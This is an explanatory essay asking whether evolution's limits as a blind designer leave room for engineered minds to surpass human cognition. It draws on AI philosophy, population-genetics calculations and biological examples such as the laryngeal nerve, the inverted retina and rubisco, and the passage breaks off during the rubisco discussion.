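# Evolution as a designer of minds, and whether engineered minds can surpass human cognition

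## The argument, the opposing view and their terms

Natural selection, the spread of heritable variants that leave more descendants, produced the human brain without foresight. Some philosophers and computer scientists infer that the human mind is an ordinary design with plenty of room for improvement, and that engineers can build minds that surpass it. Others answer that people know far too little about how thinking works to improve on it. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), but most of the relevant facts come from evolutionary biology, physics, psychology and the practice of training neural networks.

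### The argument in four premises

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, gives the reasoning in a few lines. Evolution cannot think ahead. Humans are "just the first generally intelligent system that worked", and nobody has reason to expect the first working system to be close to the best one. The people who build AI also escape many of the constraints under which brains evolved. Spelled out, that comes to four premises:

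1. Natural selection is a limited designer. ("Designer" is a figure of speech for a process that keeps or discards small variations on bodies that already exist.)
2. The human mind therefore falls short of what is physically possible.
3. Humans stand near the bottom of the range of general intelligence.
4. Engineers can find better designs.

*General intelligence* here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. For example, a person who has never kept bees can learn to run a hive and can also settle a tax dispute. A pocket calculator is better than that person at long division but cannot do either of those things.

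The "therefore" in premise 2 needs defending. A blind process can still reach an excellent result if the problem is easy or the process runs long enough, so it matters how limited natural selection is, and in what ways.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first two, since a mind could fall only slightly short of the best possible one. Its usual support is the threshold claim that humans have only just enough general intelligence to start a technological civilization, because the first species to reach that level began building one before it could evolve much further. Even if this is right, it shows only that humans are near the minimum needed for such a civilization. To place them near the bottom of a range, one must also show that much greater intelligence is possible. The distance between human ability and the best that is physically possible is called *headroom*.

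"Falls short" also covers two different situations. A *kludge* is a design that works but is worse than another that would meet the same needs under the same physical constraints. A kitchen light with its switch in the hallway is a kludge if the same wire would have reached the kitchen door. A *constrained optimum* is the best design possible with fixed materials, energy, size and purpose, even if it looks clumsy. A folding bicycle rides worse than a full-sized one, but it may be the best bicycle that fits under a train seat.

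If the brain is a kludge, a better one could exist with the same tissue, energy and skull, whereas if it is a constrained optimum, a better mind needs other materials, more power or more room. Premise 2 can be true in either case, because the range of physically possible minds extends well beyond those that fit in a skull and run on food. The distinction matters more for premise 4, because it determines whether engineers should look for mistakes to correct or constraints to remove.

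A kludge could survive millions of years of selection if it is a *local optimum*, a design that every small change makes worse, although a very different design would be better. Many living rooms are like this. Moving any one piece of furniture blocks a door or a window, and finding the better arrangement requires emptying the room.

### From Moravec to the present

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, compared intelligence to flight. He pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aircraft, and that engineers had far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. He expected machine intelligence to follow the same course. Early aviation had lacked engine power, and he estimated that AI needed about a millionfold increase in computing power.

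Moravec also gave a reason why evolution should leave room for improvement. Finding the best assembly of many parts usually means examining a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Settling small subassemblies first and then combining them takes far fewer trials, but the product probably uses more parts, and uses them less efficiently, than the best design would. For illustration, with thirty parts and two options for each, an exhaustive search covers about a billion combinations, while six stages of five parts take 6 × 32 = 192 trials, plus perhaps 64 more to plan how the stages fit together. Evolution built in such stages, from molecules to cells to organs, and Moravec presumed that far smaller and more efficient equivalents of human beings are possible, but that evolution had lacked the "time or space" to develop them.

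In the same essay he said that the nerve circuits biologists had mapped were efficient and clever, because surplus tissue uses an animal's energy. The two remarks are compatible, since selection can finely tune each circuit within an overall plan that nobody starting from scratch would choose.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy 1976). He shared the general optimism but saw no guarantee that the field's ideas at the time would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power. He also supported premise 4 in passing, arguing that a designer can reach some designs that evolution cannot, and that nature has only recently evolved a mechanism for making improvements by design. Moravec revised his essay and added, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent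 Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), that if a thing has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. This supports only the claim that design can match what evolved, and a further argument is needed to show that design can surpass it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out an argument he called the evolutionary argument, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later made more formal. He argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence, that if evolution could do this, people can do it before long, and that they therefore will, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents them. The middle step rests on the idea that if a process with no intelligence could do it, intelligent beings should be able to do it much faster.

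To get past the human level, Chalmers added an extension premise that people will reach human-level AI by a method they can then easily improve, and that the improved method will yield something smarter. Machine learning probably qualifies. A faithful simulation of a human brain may not, since beyond a certain point making it more accurate does not make it smarter. Chalmers also listed three possible objections: humans might already be as intelligent as any system could be, they might be at a local optimum with no easy path to anything better, or their ability to create intelligence might stop at exactly the human level. He found none of these very plausible in advance, but did not rule them out.

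He also offered a fallback version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. It requires only a particular capacity, such as programming, that helps its possessor create systems with more of that capacity, and a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about. He granted that whether such links hold in machines as they do in humans is far from trivial.

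Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the third premise famous. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*), which filled that niche because it got there first. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review by Brundage (2015), summarises a comparison that the book borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is likely to be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The web essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* extends the scale down to the mouse, which is much further from the village idiot than the idiot is from Einstein. These comparisons explain what premise 3 means but are not an argument for it, because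 the upper half of the scale is hypothetical, unlike the real animals in the lower half.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) judged it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. Their main reasons are that people can speed up a digital system, enlarge its memory and copy it along with everything it has learned, and can do none of this to a brain. These reasons support premise 2 without depending on how well evolution designed the brain. The comparison also shifts from one mind against another to an organisation of machines. *From AGI to ASI* reserves "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem.

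They treat intelligence as a continuum, and they borrow a formal measure to make sense of that, the Legg-Hutter score. For an agent $\pi$ it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ runs over all computable tasks, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect on the task, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies the task, so that simpler tasks count for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but no computer can run it exactly; real machines can only approximate it from below. Any ceiling that matters for headroom therefore lies somewhere under AIXI. Nobody has calculated where humans fall on this scale, and Genewein and colleagues use the score to ground the idea of a continuum, not to measure anyone.

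### The opposing argument

The reply is shorter:

1. Nobody can improve on what they do not understand.
2. People understand cognition too poorly.

It follows that nobody can yet hope to succeed in building a better mind. The physicist David Deutsch is the clearest proponent of this view. In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, summarised by Gizmodo, he argued that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence must be possible, but that six decades of research had made virtually no progress towards it and that a breakthrough in the basic understanding of cognition must come first. He compared hoping to succeed without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are built tall enough, which is close to the reverse of Moravec's picture. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, expressed a related worry when he wrote of a "complexity brake" on the science of the mind.

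Many people accept the second premise and remain optimistic. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, but he saw this ignorance as a cause of delay and still thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100. Deutsch also holds the first premise, and the dispute is mainly about that one. Much depends on what "understand" means in it. It could mean knowing how a thing works, or only knowing how to tell a better version from a worse one, as a baker who has never studied yeast can improve a loaf by tasting it.

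In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay published by his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky answers the appeal to mystery by arguing that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about the ignorant person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon. He is right, and his point refutes the argument that nobody could ever build intelligence because nobody understands it. It doesn't refute Deutsch, who agrees that intelligence is a physical process that a machine could carry out. Deutsch could also accept Yudkowsky's next claim, that someone who understood intelligence deeply enough could create and shape it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* replies more directly by returning to flight and describing an imaginary sceptic who rules out early aircraft because nobody can yet explain how birds soar or keep their balance.

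In 2015, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who later became known for warning about advanced AI, raised a different doubt. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit intelligence, and that humans might already face this limit. Computers would then become as smart as people, with quicker access to more knowledge, but no smarter. This is an objection to headroom, so it challenges premise 3 and perhaps premise 2, while Deutsch's objection challenges premise 4. Bengio offered it as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses.

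### Three conclusions that people run together

The weakest conclusion, that better minds are physically possible, requires only premise 2. Premise 1 is one reason to believe premise 2, and facts about the speed and size of machines may be another. Premise 3 adds only how much better such minds could be. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge that shares its title with the later book, Bostrom (2009) claimed no more than this when he wrote that machines can "in principle" process information as efficiently as nervous systems, or more so. The opposing argument doesn't affect this conclusion, because what is physically possible doesn't depend on what people understand.

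The claim that people can build such minds is stronger and also needs premise 4. A mind better than the human one could be physically possible but beyond human skill, as a quartz wristwatch was in 1400. The opposing argument applies to this stronger claim. If people understand cognition too poorly today, they cannot build a better mind today, but that could change as the science improves. To show that they never will, a critic has to add that the understanding will never come or will always be too shallow. Deutsch does not claim this. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the points raised at a discussion in Cambridge included that artificial general intelligence is inevitable but very hard, and that there is no sign it is imminent.

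The strongest conclusion is that people will build better minds soon. It requires everything the second conclusion does, plus a claim about pace, and none of the four premises contains a date. In 1978 Moravec thought that human equivalence might come "by the next decade". The statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers credits with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion, had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected the decisive moment by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that some of the people leading AI development now believe machines are at the point of speeding up their own evolution.

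## How natural selection designs, and where it gets stuck

Natural selection is in effect a search through possible designs. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction produce variants, which offspring inherit. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, and the next round of variation starts from them.

The search works because it is cumulative. A stretch of DNA a thousand letters long, enough for a medium-sized protein, has 4^1000 possible sequences, or about 10^602, far too many to sample at random. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, François Jacob (1977) put the chance of getting a working protein by random assembly at practically zero. Nearly everything new in biology since the earliest cells must therefore be an altered version of something old. On the hypothesis he reported, the process usually begins when a gene is accidentally duplicated. One copy keeps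 doing its original job while the other accumulates mutations and sometimes acquires a new function.

### Tinkering without foresight

Jacob objected to comparing natural selection with an engineer and compared it with a tinkerer instead. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the task, and a good one gets close to the best result the technology of the day allows. A tinkerer has no plan and uses whatever is lying around, for example by turning an old bicycle wheel into a roulette wheel.

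His example was the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, so fish with small pouches in the oesophagus did better, and over many generations the pouches enlarged into lungs. An engineer can leave a machine unusable while rebuilding it, but the fish had to be able to survive and breed at every stage. If a lineage could not swallow for one generation, it would go extinct.

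The contrast overstates engineers' freedom, since they also build on old parts. Computer keyboards, for example, still have a letter layout that came from mechanical typewriters. But an engineer can throw out an old design, or accept a worse prototype for the sake of a later gain, and natural selection can do neither. Jacob also considered the human brain a product of tinkering, and compared adding a new cortex to old emotional centres to putting a jet engine on a horse cart. He took that anatomy from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, whose scheme most neuroscientists have since dropped, so the lung is a better example.

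### The arithmetic of one mutation

Even a clearly useful mutation usually disappears. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, used two standard formulas to show how slow and wasteful the process is. Suppose that carriers of a new mutation leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. If *s* is small and the population is large, the chance that the mutation eventually spreads to everyone, which geneticists call *fixation*, is about

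$$P \approx 2s$$

and a mutation that succeeds takes about

$$T \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations to do so, where *N* is the size of the population.

The first formula reflects the risk of loss by chance while carriers are few. A single carrier passes on 1 + *s* copies on average, but the actual number varies and is often zero. Let *P* be the chance that one copy founds a lasting line. If the number of copies passed on follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that none of them founds a lasting line is $e^{-(1+s)P}$, so $1 - P = e^{-(1+s)P}$. For small *s*, *P* is close to 2*s*.

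The second formula comes from an equation for the share *x* of the population that carries the mutation, $dx/dt = s\,x(1-x)$. *Natural selection and gene substitution* shows that equations of this form describe the spread reasonably well whether the population is growing, shrinking or stable. The spread is slow at first, when there are few carriers to multiply, and again near the end, when there are few non-carriers left to replace. Going from a single carrier to a single remaining non-carrier takes 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

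A mutation with a 3% advantage (*s* = 0.03) in a population of 100,000 has a 6% chance of reaching fixation, which would take about 770 generations, or roughly 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. An advantage of 3% is large for a mutation. Yudkowsky also calculates that a mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million would take 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years.

These times exclude the wait for the mutation to occur. In a population of a million with one copying error per hundred million letters, a particular change turns up about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of lasting, the average wait for one that does is nearly 1,700 generations, which is longer than it then takes to spread.

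Adaptations with interdependent parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose that gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also carry gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is only 0.1%. In practice, B can spread only once A is common, a third gene that depends on B can spread only once B is common, and so on. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer relies on languages and tools that other people spent decades developing, but could plan two parts together even without them.

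The formula 2*s* also assumes that selection is strong compared with chance. In any finite population some genes become commoner by luck, a process called *genetic drift*. A population of *N* people carries 2*N* copies of each gene, and if no copy has an advantage, each has a 1 in 2*N* chance of being the ancestor of all later copies. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula that covers both selection and drift. In its simplest form it is

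$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-4N_e s}}$$

where *N<sub>e</sub>*, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. It is usually well below the headcount. A common estimate for much of the human past is about 10,000, which gives these figures:

| Advantage *s* | Chance of fixation | Relative to a mutation with no effect |
|---|---|---|
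| 0.001 | 0.2% | 40 times |
| 0.00005, which is 1/(2*N<sub>e</sub>*) | 0.012% | 2.3 times |
| 0.000005 | 0.0055% | 1.1 times |
| 0 | 0.005% | 1 |
| −0.000005 | 0.0045% | 0.9 times |

Once the advantage is well below 1/(2*N<sub>e</sub>*), a slightly helpful mutation is hardly more likely to spread than a slightly harmful one. The advantage is measured in number of offspring, so a change that made people much better at geometry would still drift if it added less than one child in 20,000.

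### Peaks, valleys and the paths between them

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the possible genotypes as a landscape. Neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and height stands for fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring. Selection moves a population uphill towards a peak, or local optimum, and Wright worried that a species would get stuck on a low one.

Peaks arise because genes interact, so a mutation can help in one genetic background and harm in another. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments. In the best known, Weinreich and colleagues (2006) took a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance and five mutations that together make it highly effective. They built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance each gave. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rose at every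 step in only 18 of them. The interactions blocked most routes to the best version, but selection could still reach it.

Landscapes drawn on paper have two horizontal dimensions, but a genome has thousands or more, and the extra dimensions can provide ways round a valley. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, gives a small example in which a third gene changes, makes an otherwise harmful step beneficial, and then changes back. Measured landscapes suggest that such routes can be plentiful. For one bacterial enzyme, experimenters found a very rugged landscape, but nearly all of its high peaks could be reached from the same huge set of starting points. Some theoretical landscapes have fewer peaks but contain interactions that block every long uphill path. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone is a poor guide to whether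 a population can reach the high peaks.

Each of these experiments covers only one or a few genes. Nobody has measured the fitness landscape around the human brain, so a local optimum is a possible but unproven explanation for flaws in human thinking.

On rugged landscapes, natural selection's lack of foresight does limit long-term adaptation. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so lineages that copy their DNA accurately do better in the short run. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that on rugged landscapes the mutation rate typically evolves to a value too low for the best adaptation in the long run. Programmers saw the same failure when they let mutation rates evolve in artificial systems. The method worked on toy problems, but on complex ones the rates usually settled at poor values.

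### Theoretical speed limits

In "The Cost of Natural Selection" (1957), which Haldane's *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990) reprints, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with another. In the simplest case, with one gene copy per individual, the share of each generation that selection removes is *s*(1 − *x*). Adding this up over the whole spread, with the equation given earlier, yields

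$$\int s(1-x)\,dt = \int_{x_0}^{1} \frac{dx}{x} = \ln\frac{1}{x_0}$$

The advantage *s* cancels out, so the total number of deaths depends only on the starting share *x*<sub>0</sub>. Stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but takes proportionately fewer generations. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane took a typical total to be 30 times the number of individuals in a generation.

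A species can withstand only so many of these deaths. If it completes one substitution every *n* generations, its average fitness falls to about $e^{-30/n}$ of the optimum. At one substitution every 300 generations, which Haldane thought realistic, the loss is about 10%. At one every 7.5 generations, fitness would fall to about 2% of the optimum and the species would probably die out. At Haldane's rate, the roughly seven million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated would allow about 900 substitutions.

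That figure depends heavily on the assumption of *hard selection*, in which an individual dies because it falls below a fixed standard, regardless of how its rivals do. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* points out that Haldane's limit requires this kind of selection. If a pond can feed only a hundred frogs and a thousand hatch, nine hundred will die anyway, and selection on many genes at once can affect which ones die without causing any extra deaths. P. J. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overestimated the cost, but that it still left most species incompletely adapted most of the time and only slightly better than their competitors. Haldane himself made an exception for colonists of empty habitats and expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

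The physicist David MacKay obtained a much higher limit in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. Without sex, the population gains at most about one bit of information per generation, the amount a choice between two halves can supply. With sex, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits, which is 10,000 for a genome with a hundred million sites. This is because recombination spreads the offspring's fitness around the parental average by an amount proportional to √*G*, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by a fixed fraction of that spread.

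Ten thousand improvements per generation is about three million times Haldane's rate, mostly because the two models make different assumptions. In MacKay's model, the sites contribute independently, the population keeps plenty of variation, and a single death can remove thousands of bad variants at once. Haldane counted the deaths required for each gene separately. Neither model closely describes the human past, and the large gap between their rates is a reason not to treat either as a measurement.

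Both calculations assume that a population can reach a fitness peak. Kaznatcheev questioned this with tools from computer science. He studied a standard family of landscapes in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on itself and *K* other genes. He proved that when *K* is 2 or more, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak, even a local one, takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, where *n* is the number of genes and *c* is a positive constant. He also showed that on some landscapes with only one peak, a population that takes uphill steps at random will almost certainly need a number of steps that grows faster than any power of *n*, even though every starting point has an uphill path to the peak of at most *n* steps. In a 2019 paper that Srivastava and colleagues quote, he described a landscape with 120 genes on which reaching the peak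 would take longer than the time since the Big Bang, even if a new mutation arose and spread through the entire population every second. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, similarly found that on many landscapes the time to find a sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even where broad slopes lead towards the target.

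Kaznatcheev's proofs concern the worst case. They assume a landscape that never changes and a population that completes one uphill step before starting another. A further result covers any efficient process, but it depends on an unproved conjecture in computer science. Some landscapes are provably easy. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that any series of improvements reaches a local peak in a small number of steps if the relevant interactions between genes form a tree, with no closed loops. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether hard landscapes are common in nature or exist there at all. Kaznatcheev's best evidence for hard landscapes in nature is a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* that was still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in constant conditions, but he concedes that it might have been moving from one easy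 peak to the next.

If he is right about nature, many of a species' traits are still improving, and small changes could improve them further. The usual picture of a species trapped on a low peak would be wrong for those traits.

All the limits on speed apply to the genome as a whole, so selection for intelligence shares them with selection for other traits. Under hard selection, a population that loses many of its children to malaria can lose fewer to selection on memory. Selection also raises intelligence only as far as intelligence increases the number of surviving descendants. Jacob called the brain humans' main adaptive feature but added that what it is adapted to "is not clear at all".

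### What blind search does well

Natural selection has had more than three billion years and enormous populations. Among a trillion bacteria, with one copying error per ten billion letters, each letter of the genome changes in about a hundred individuals every generation. The ancestors of humans had much smaller populations. Among 10,000 people, at the human error rate used earlier, a given letter changes about once in 5,000 generations. But much of the cellular machinery in a human brain is old enough to have evolved first in much larger populations.

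Selection also tests each variant in the real world, where all the physics applies, while an engineer usually tests a simplified model. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a physical chip whose logic cells software can rewire. He limited the search to a corner of 10 × 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting a steady 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary.

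Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the difference in the circuit's average output. He bred the next generation from the better strings, using recombination and an average of 2.7 mutations per string. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of the tone. The output was clean by about generation 4,100, and he stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. He had tested about 250,000 of some 10^542 possible circuits.

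The final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, and Thompson could not fully explain how it worked. The cells were not behaving as logic gates, and during the run they had produced waveforms that would look absurd to a digital designer. Some of the 32 had no path of connections to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he froze them at a constant value. He suspected they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Human designers forbid such effects, because a design that relied on them would be too complicated to work out on paper.

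Thompson believed that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, though he had no such design built for comparison. Its weaknesses also came from the search. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C to which the chip had been exposed during the search, but made errors when he opened the windows on a cool evening or put a light bulb near it. When he loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, and it needed another 100 generations to work perfectly again. Earlier attempts had failed altogether because their score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. The search succeeded only after a person had given it a score that rewarded small improvements.

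### Whether a slow search gives a bad result

Slowness alone doesn't show that natural selection produces poor designs, however feeble Yudkowsky's figures make it look. On a smooth landscape with *n* genes, any series of improvements reaches the single peak in at most *n* steps, and a population that takes a million years over them ends up with the same design as one that takes a week. Yudkowsky acknowledges that evolution has a good chance of succeeding in the long run, and that nobody can yet build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly.

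Slowness does harm the result when conditions change faster than the population can adapt, as in Darlington's picture of species that never catch up. It also matters for traits that evolved recently. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 12,000 generations, which is only enough time for about fifteen successive substitutions that take 19,000 years each, although many others can happen in parallel. Eyes have had more than 500 million years to evolve. We would therefore expect vision to be well tuned and abstract reasoning to be less so, unless reasoning mostly reuses older circuits.

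More time does not remove the other limits. A population on a local peak can stay there as long as the environment stays the same. A benefit too small to overcome drift remains too small however many generations pass. Selection still cannot favor a harmful change for the sake of a later benefit.

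## Kludges and constrained optima in body and mind

A population can get stuck on a low fitness peak, but that does not show that any particular organ or habit of thought is stuck on one. To show that a trait is a kludge, a critic has to name a rival design and show that it does the same job better with the same materials, energy and space. A jug holds more than a vacuum flask of the same outer size, but it is not a rival design because it does not keep drinks hot.

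Only physical constraints count in this test. Ancestry explains why a kludge has lasted, but if it counted as a constraint, nothing could be a kludge, because any trait could be defended as the best that selection could produce from the available parts.

A clumsy-looking trait may be a *trapped design*, a kludge that selection cannot replace by small steps. It may be a constrained optimum, with no better feasible alternative. Or it may be a good design whose environment has changed, like the human appetite for sugar, which served people well when sweet food was scarce.

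### The laryngeal nerve

The recurrent laryngeal nerve carries signals from the brain to the muscles of the voice box, at the top of the neck. It descends into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart, and climbs back up. Wedel (2011), in *A Monument of Inefficiency*, traces the detour to the embryo. The nerve grows behind the arteries before the animal has a neck. As the neck lengthens, the heart and its arteries descend into the chest and drag the nerve with them.

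The extra length is minor in humans. In the tallest giraffes, whose necks reach 2.4 metres, the whole path is nearly 5 metres long, and Wedel estimates that it exceeded 28 metres in the dinosaur *Supersaurus*.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a kludge, because a nerve running straight to the voice box would save tissue and time. The neighbouring superior laryngeal nerve already takes a fairly direct route, of less than a metre in the giraffe, so such a path is physically possible. The recurrent nerve also serves the windpipe and gullet, but the trunk it branches from runs down the neck and could supply them on the way. Giraffes partly make up for the delay caused by the longer route with thicker, better insulated fibres. In *Supersaurus*, signals in the slowest pain fibres, travelling at half a metre per second, would have taken nearly a minute to reach the brain.

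In a few people, the laryngeal nerve runs directly to the larynx. Henry et al. (2017), in *The Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve*, pooled 53 studies covering 33,571 right-side nerves and estimated that 0.7% take this route. In nearly nine out of ten cases where anatomists or surgeons reported on the arteries, the artery to the right arm was also misplaced, which can cause trouble with swallowing. On the left, they found only two cases among some 20,000 nerves, both in people whose internal organs were mirror-reversed. Wedel concludes that such anomalies could not lead to a direct nerve on both sides. Evolution is stuck with the detour more because the variant that would remove it does not seem to occur than because intermediate forms would have low fitness.

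Length alone does not make a nerve a kludge, since a signal from the tail has to travel the length of the animal to reach the brain. Some sensory cells in the largest dinosaurs ran from the tip of the tail to the base of the brain and may have been 40 to 50 metres long. Wedel treats these dinosaurs as animals approaching real physical limits.

### The retina

In the vertebrate eye, the light-detecting cells sit at the back of the retina and face away from the light, which has to pass through layers of other nerve cells to reach them. The fibres that carry the image to the brain run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, the blind spot. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) contrasts this arrangement with the camera-like eyes of octopuses and their relatives, whose detectors face the light.

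*Neuroscience needs evolution* attributes the vertebrate arrangement entirely to history. In early ancestors, the light-detecting cells pointed outward from a flat sheet of nerve tissue, and when that sheet folded into a tube, they ended up pointing inward. This did no harm to small, nearly transparent animals that used light mainly to tell day from night. Later vertebrates could not turn the cells around without wrecking the rest of the eye's development.

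How much this costs is a separate question. In *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007) studied the tall support cells that span the retina from front to back. *Refractive Index Engineering* (2025) gives the figures. The stalks of these cells have a refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows light, of 1.380, against 1.358 for the bodies of nearby nerve cells. Light inside the higher-index material reflects off the boundary if it strikes at a shallow enough angle, which is how a glass fibre carries a telephone call. Here the limit is

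$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{1.358}{1.380}\right) \approx 10^\circ$$

from the axis of the cell. Light that enters through a pupil 3 millimetres wide reaches the centre of the retina within about 5° of straight on, so cells lined up with the incoming light can trap it.

To test this, the experimenters used laser beams to hold single living cells between two optical fibres. In a fluid that mimicked the retina, about as much light reached the far fibre as when the two fibres touched, provided that the light ran through the cell in the same direction as in the eye. Cells in the retina are packed together rather than surrounded by uniform fluid, but *Müller Glial Cell-Provided Cellular Light Guidance through the Vital Guinea-Pig Retina* reports that Müller cells also keep scattering low in living retinal tissue. In 2010, simulations by the physicists Amichai Labin and Erez Ribak suggested that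 the cells also sharpen vision by passing on light that comes directly from the pupil and filtering out stray light.

According to vision-research.eu, this mechanism cannot carry the image in the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, where the light-detecting cells are packed more densely than the Müller cells. The retina instead has a pit there, where the overlying nerve layers are pushed aside.

SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* treats the inverted retina's presence in all vertebrates as a sign that it is efficient. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against this kind of reasoning in their 1979 essay on the spandrels of San Marco. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that form wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics in Venice fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.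 Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists split organisms into traits, invented a purpose for each, and replaced any purpose that failed with another. All vertebrates inherited their retina from a common ancestor, so the thousands of species that have it did not evolve it independently.

The vertebrate retina's inverted design is not necessarily bad. Baden and Nilsson argue in *Is our retina really upside down?* that it offers many benefits that vertebrates might never have exploited if their eyes had started the other way round. One commonly cited benefit is that the light detectors lie against a layer of tissue that nourishes them and recycles their pigment.

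The vertebrate retina therefore seems stuck in its current arrangement, but nobody has shown that the octopus arrangement would serve a vertebrate better overall. Light guiding isn't an advantage over the octopus eye, because it mostly corrects a problem that the octopus eye doesn't have. The blind spot is still a flaw, but a small one, because each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot.

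### Rubisco

Rubisco is the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar in photosynthesis, and it has captured nearly all the carbon in living things. It is slow, so plants need a lot of it. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* puts the world's stock at about 0.7 billion tonnes. Rubisco also sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, and repairing the damage uses energy. According to *The Diverse AAA+ Machines that Repair Inhibited Rubisco Active Sites*, the repair pathway in C3 plants, a common type that includes wheat and rice, runs at about 20% of the rate of photosynthesis.

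Some enzymes are much faster than rubisco. Carbonic anhydrase can process about a million molecules of carbon dioxide a second. But it only turns the gas into bicarbonate and builds no sugar, so comparing its speed with rubisco's isn't fair.

Part of the problem is that the environment has changed. *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* (Bouvier, Emms and Kelly, 2024) notes that the enzyme evolved about three billion years ago, when the air held at least a hundred times as much carbon dioxide as now and at most a thousandth of the oxygen. Confusing the two gases did almost no harm then. Oxygen has since been plentiful for hundreds of millions of years, but selection still has not removed the error.

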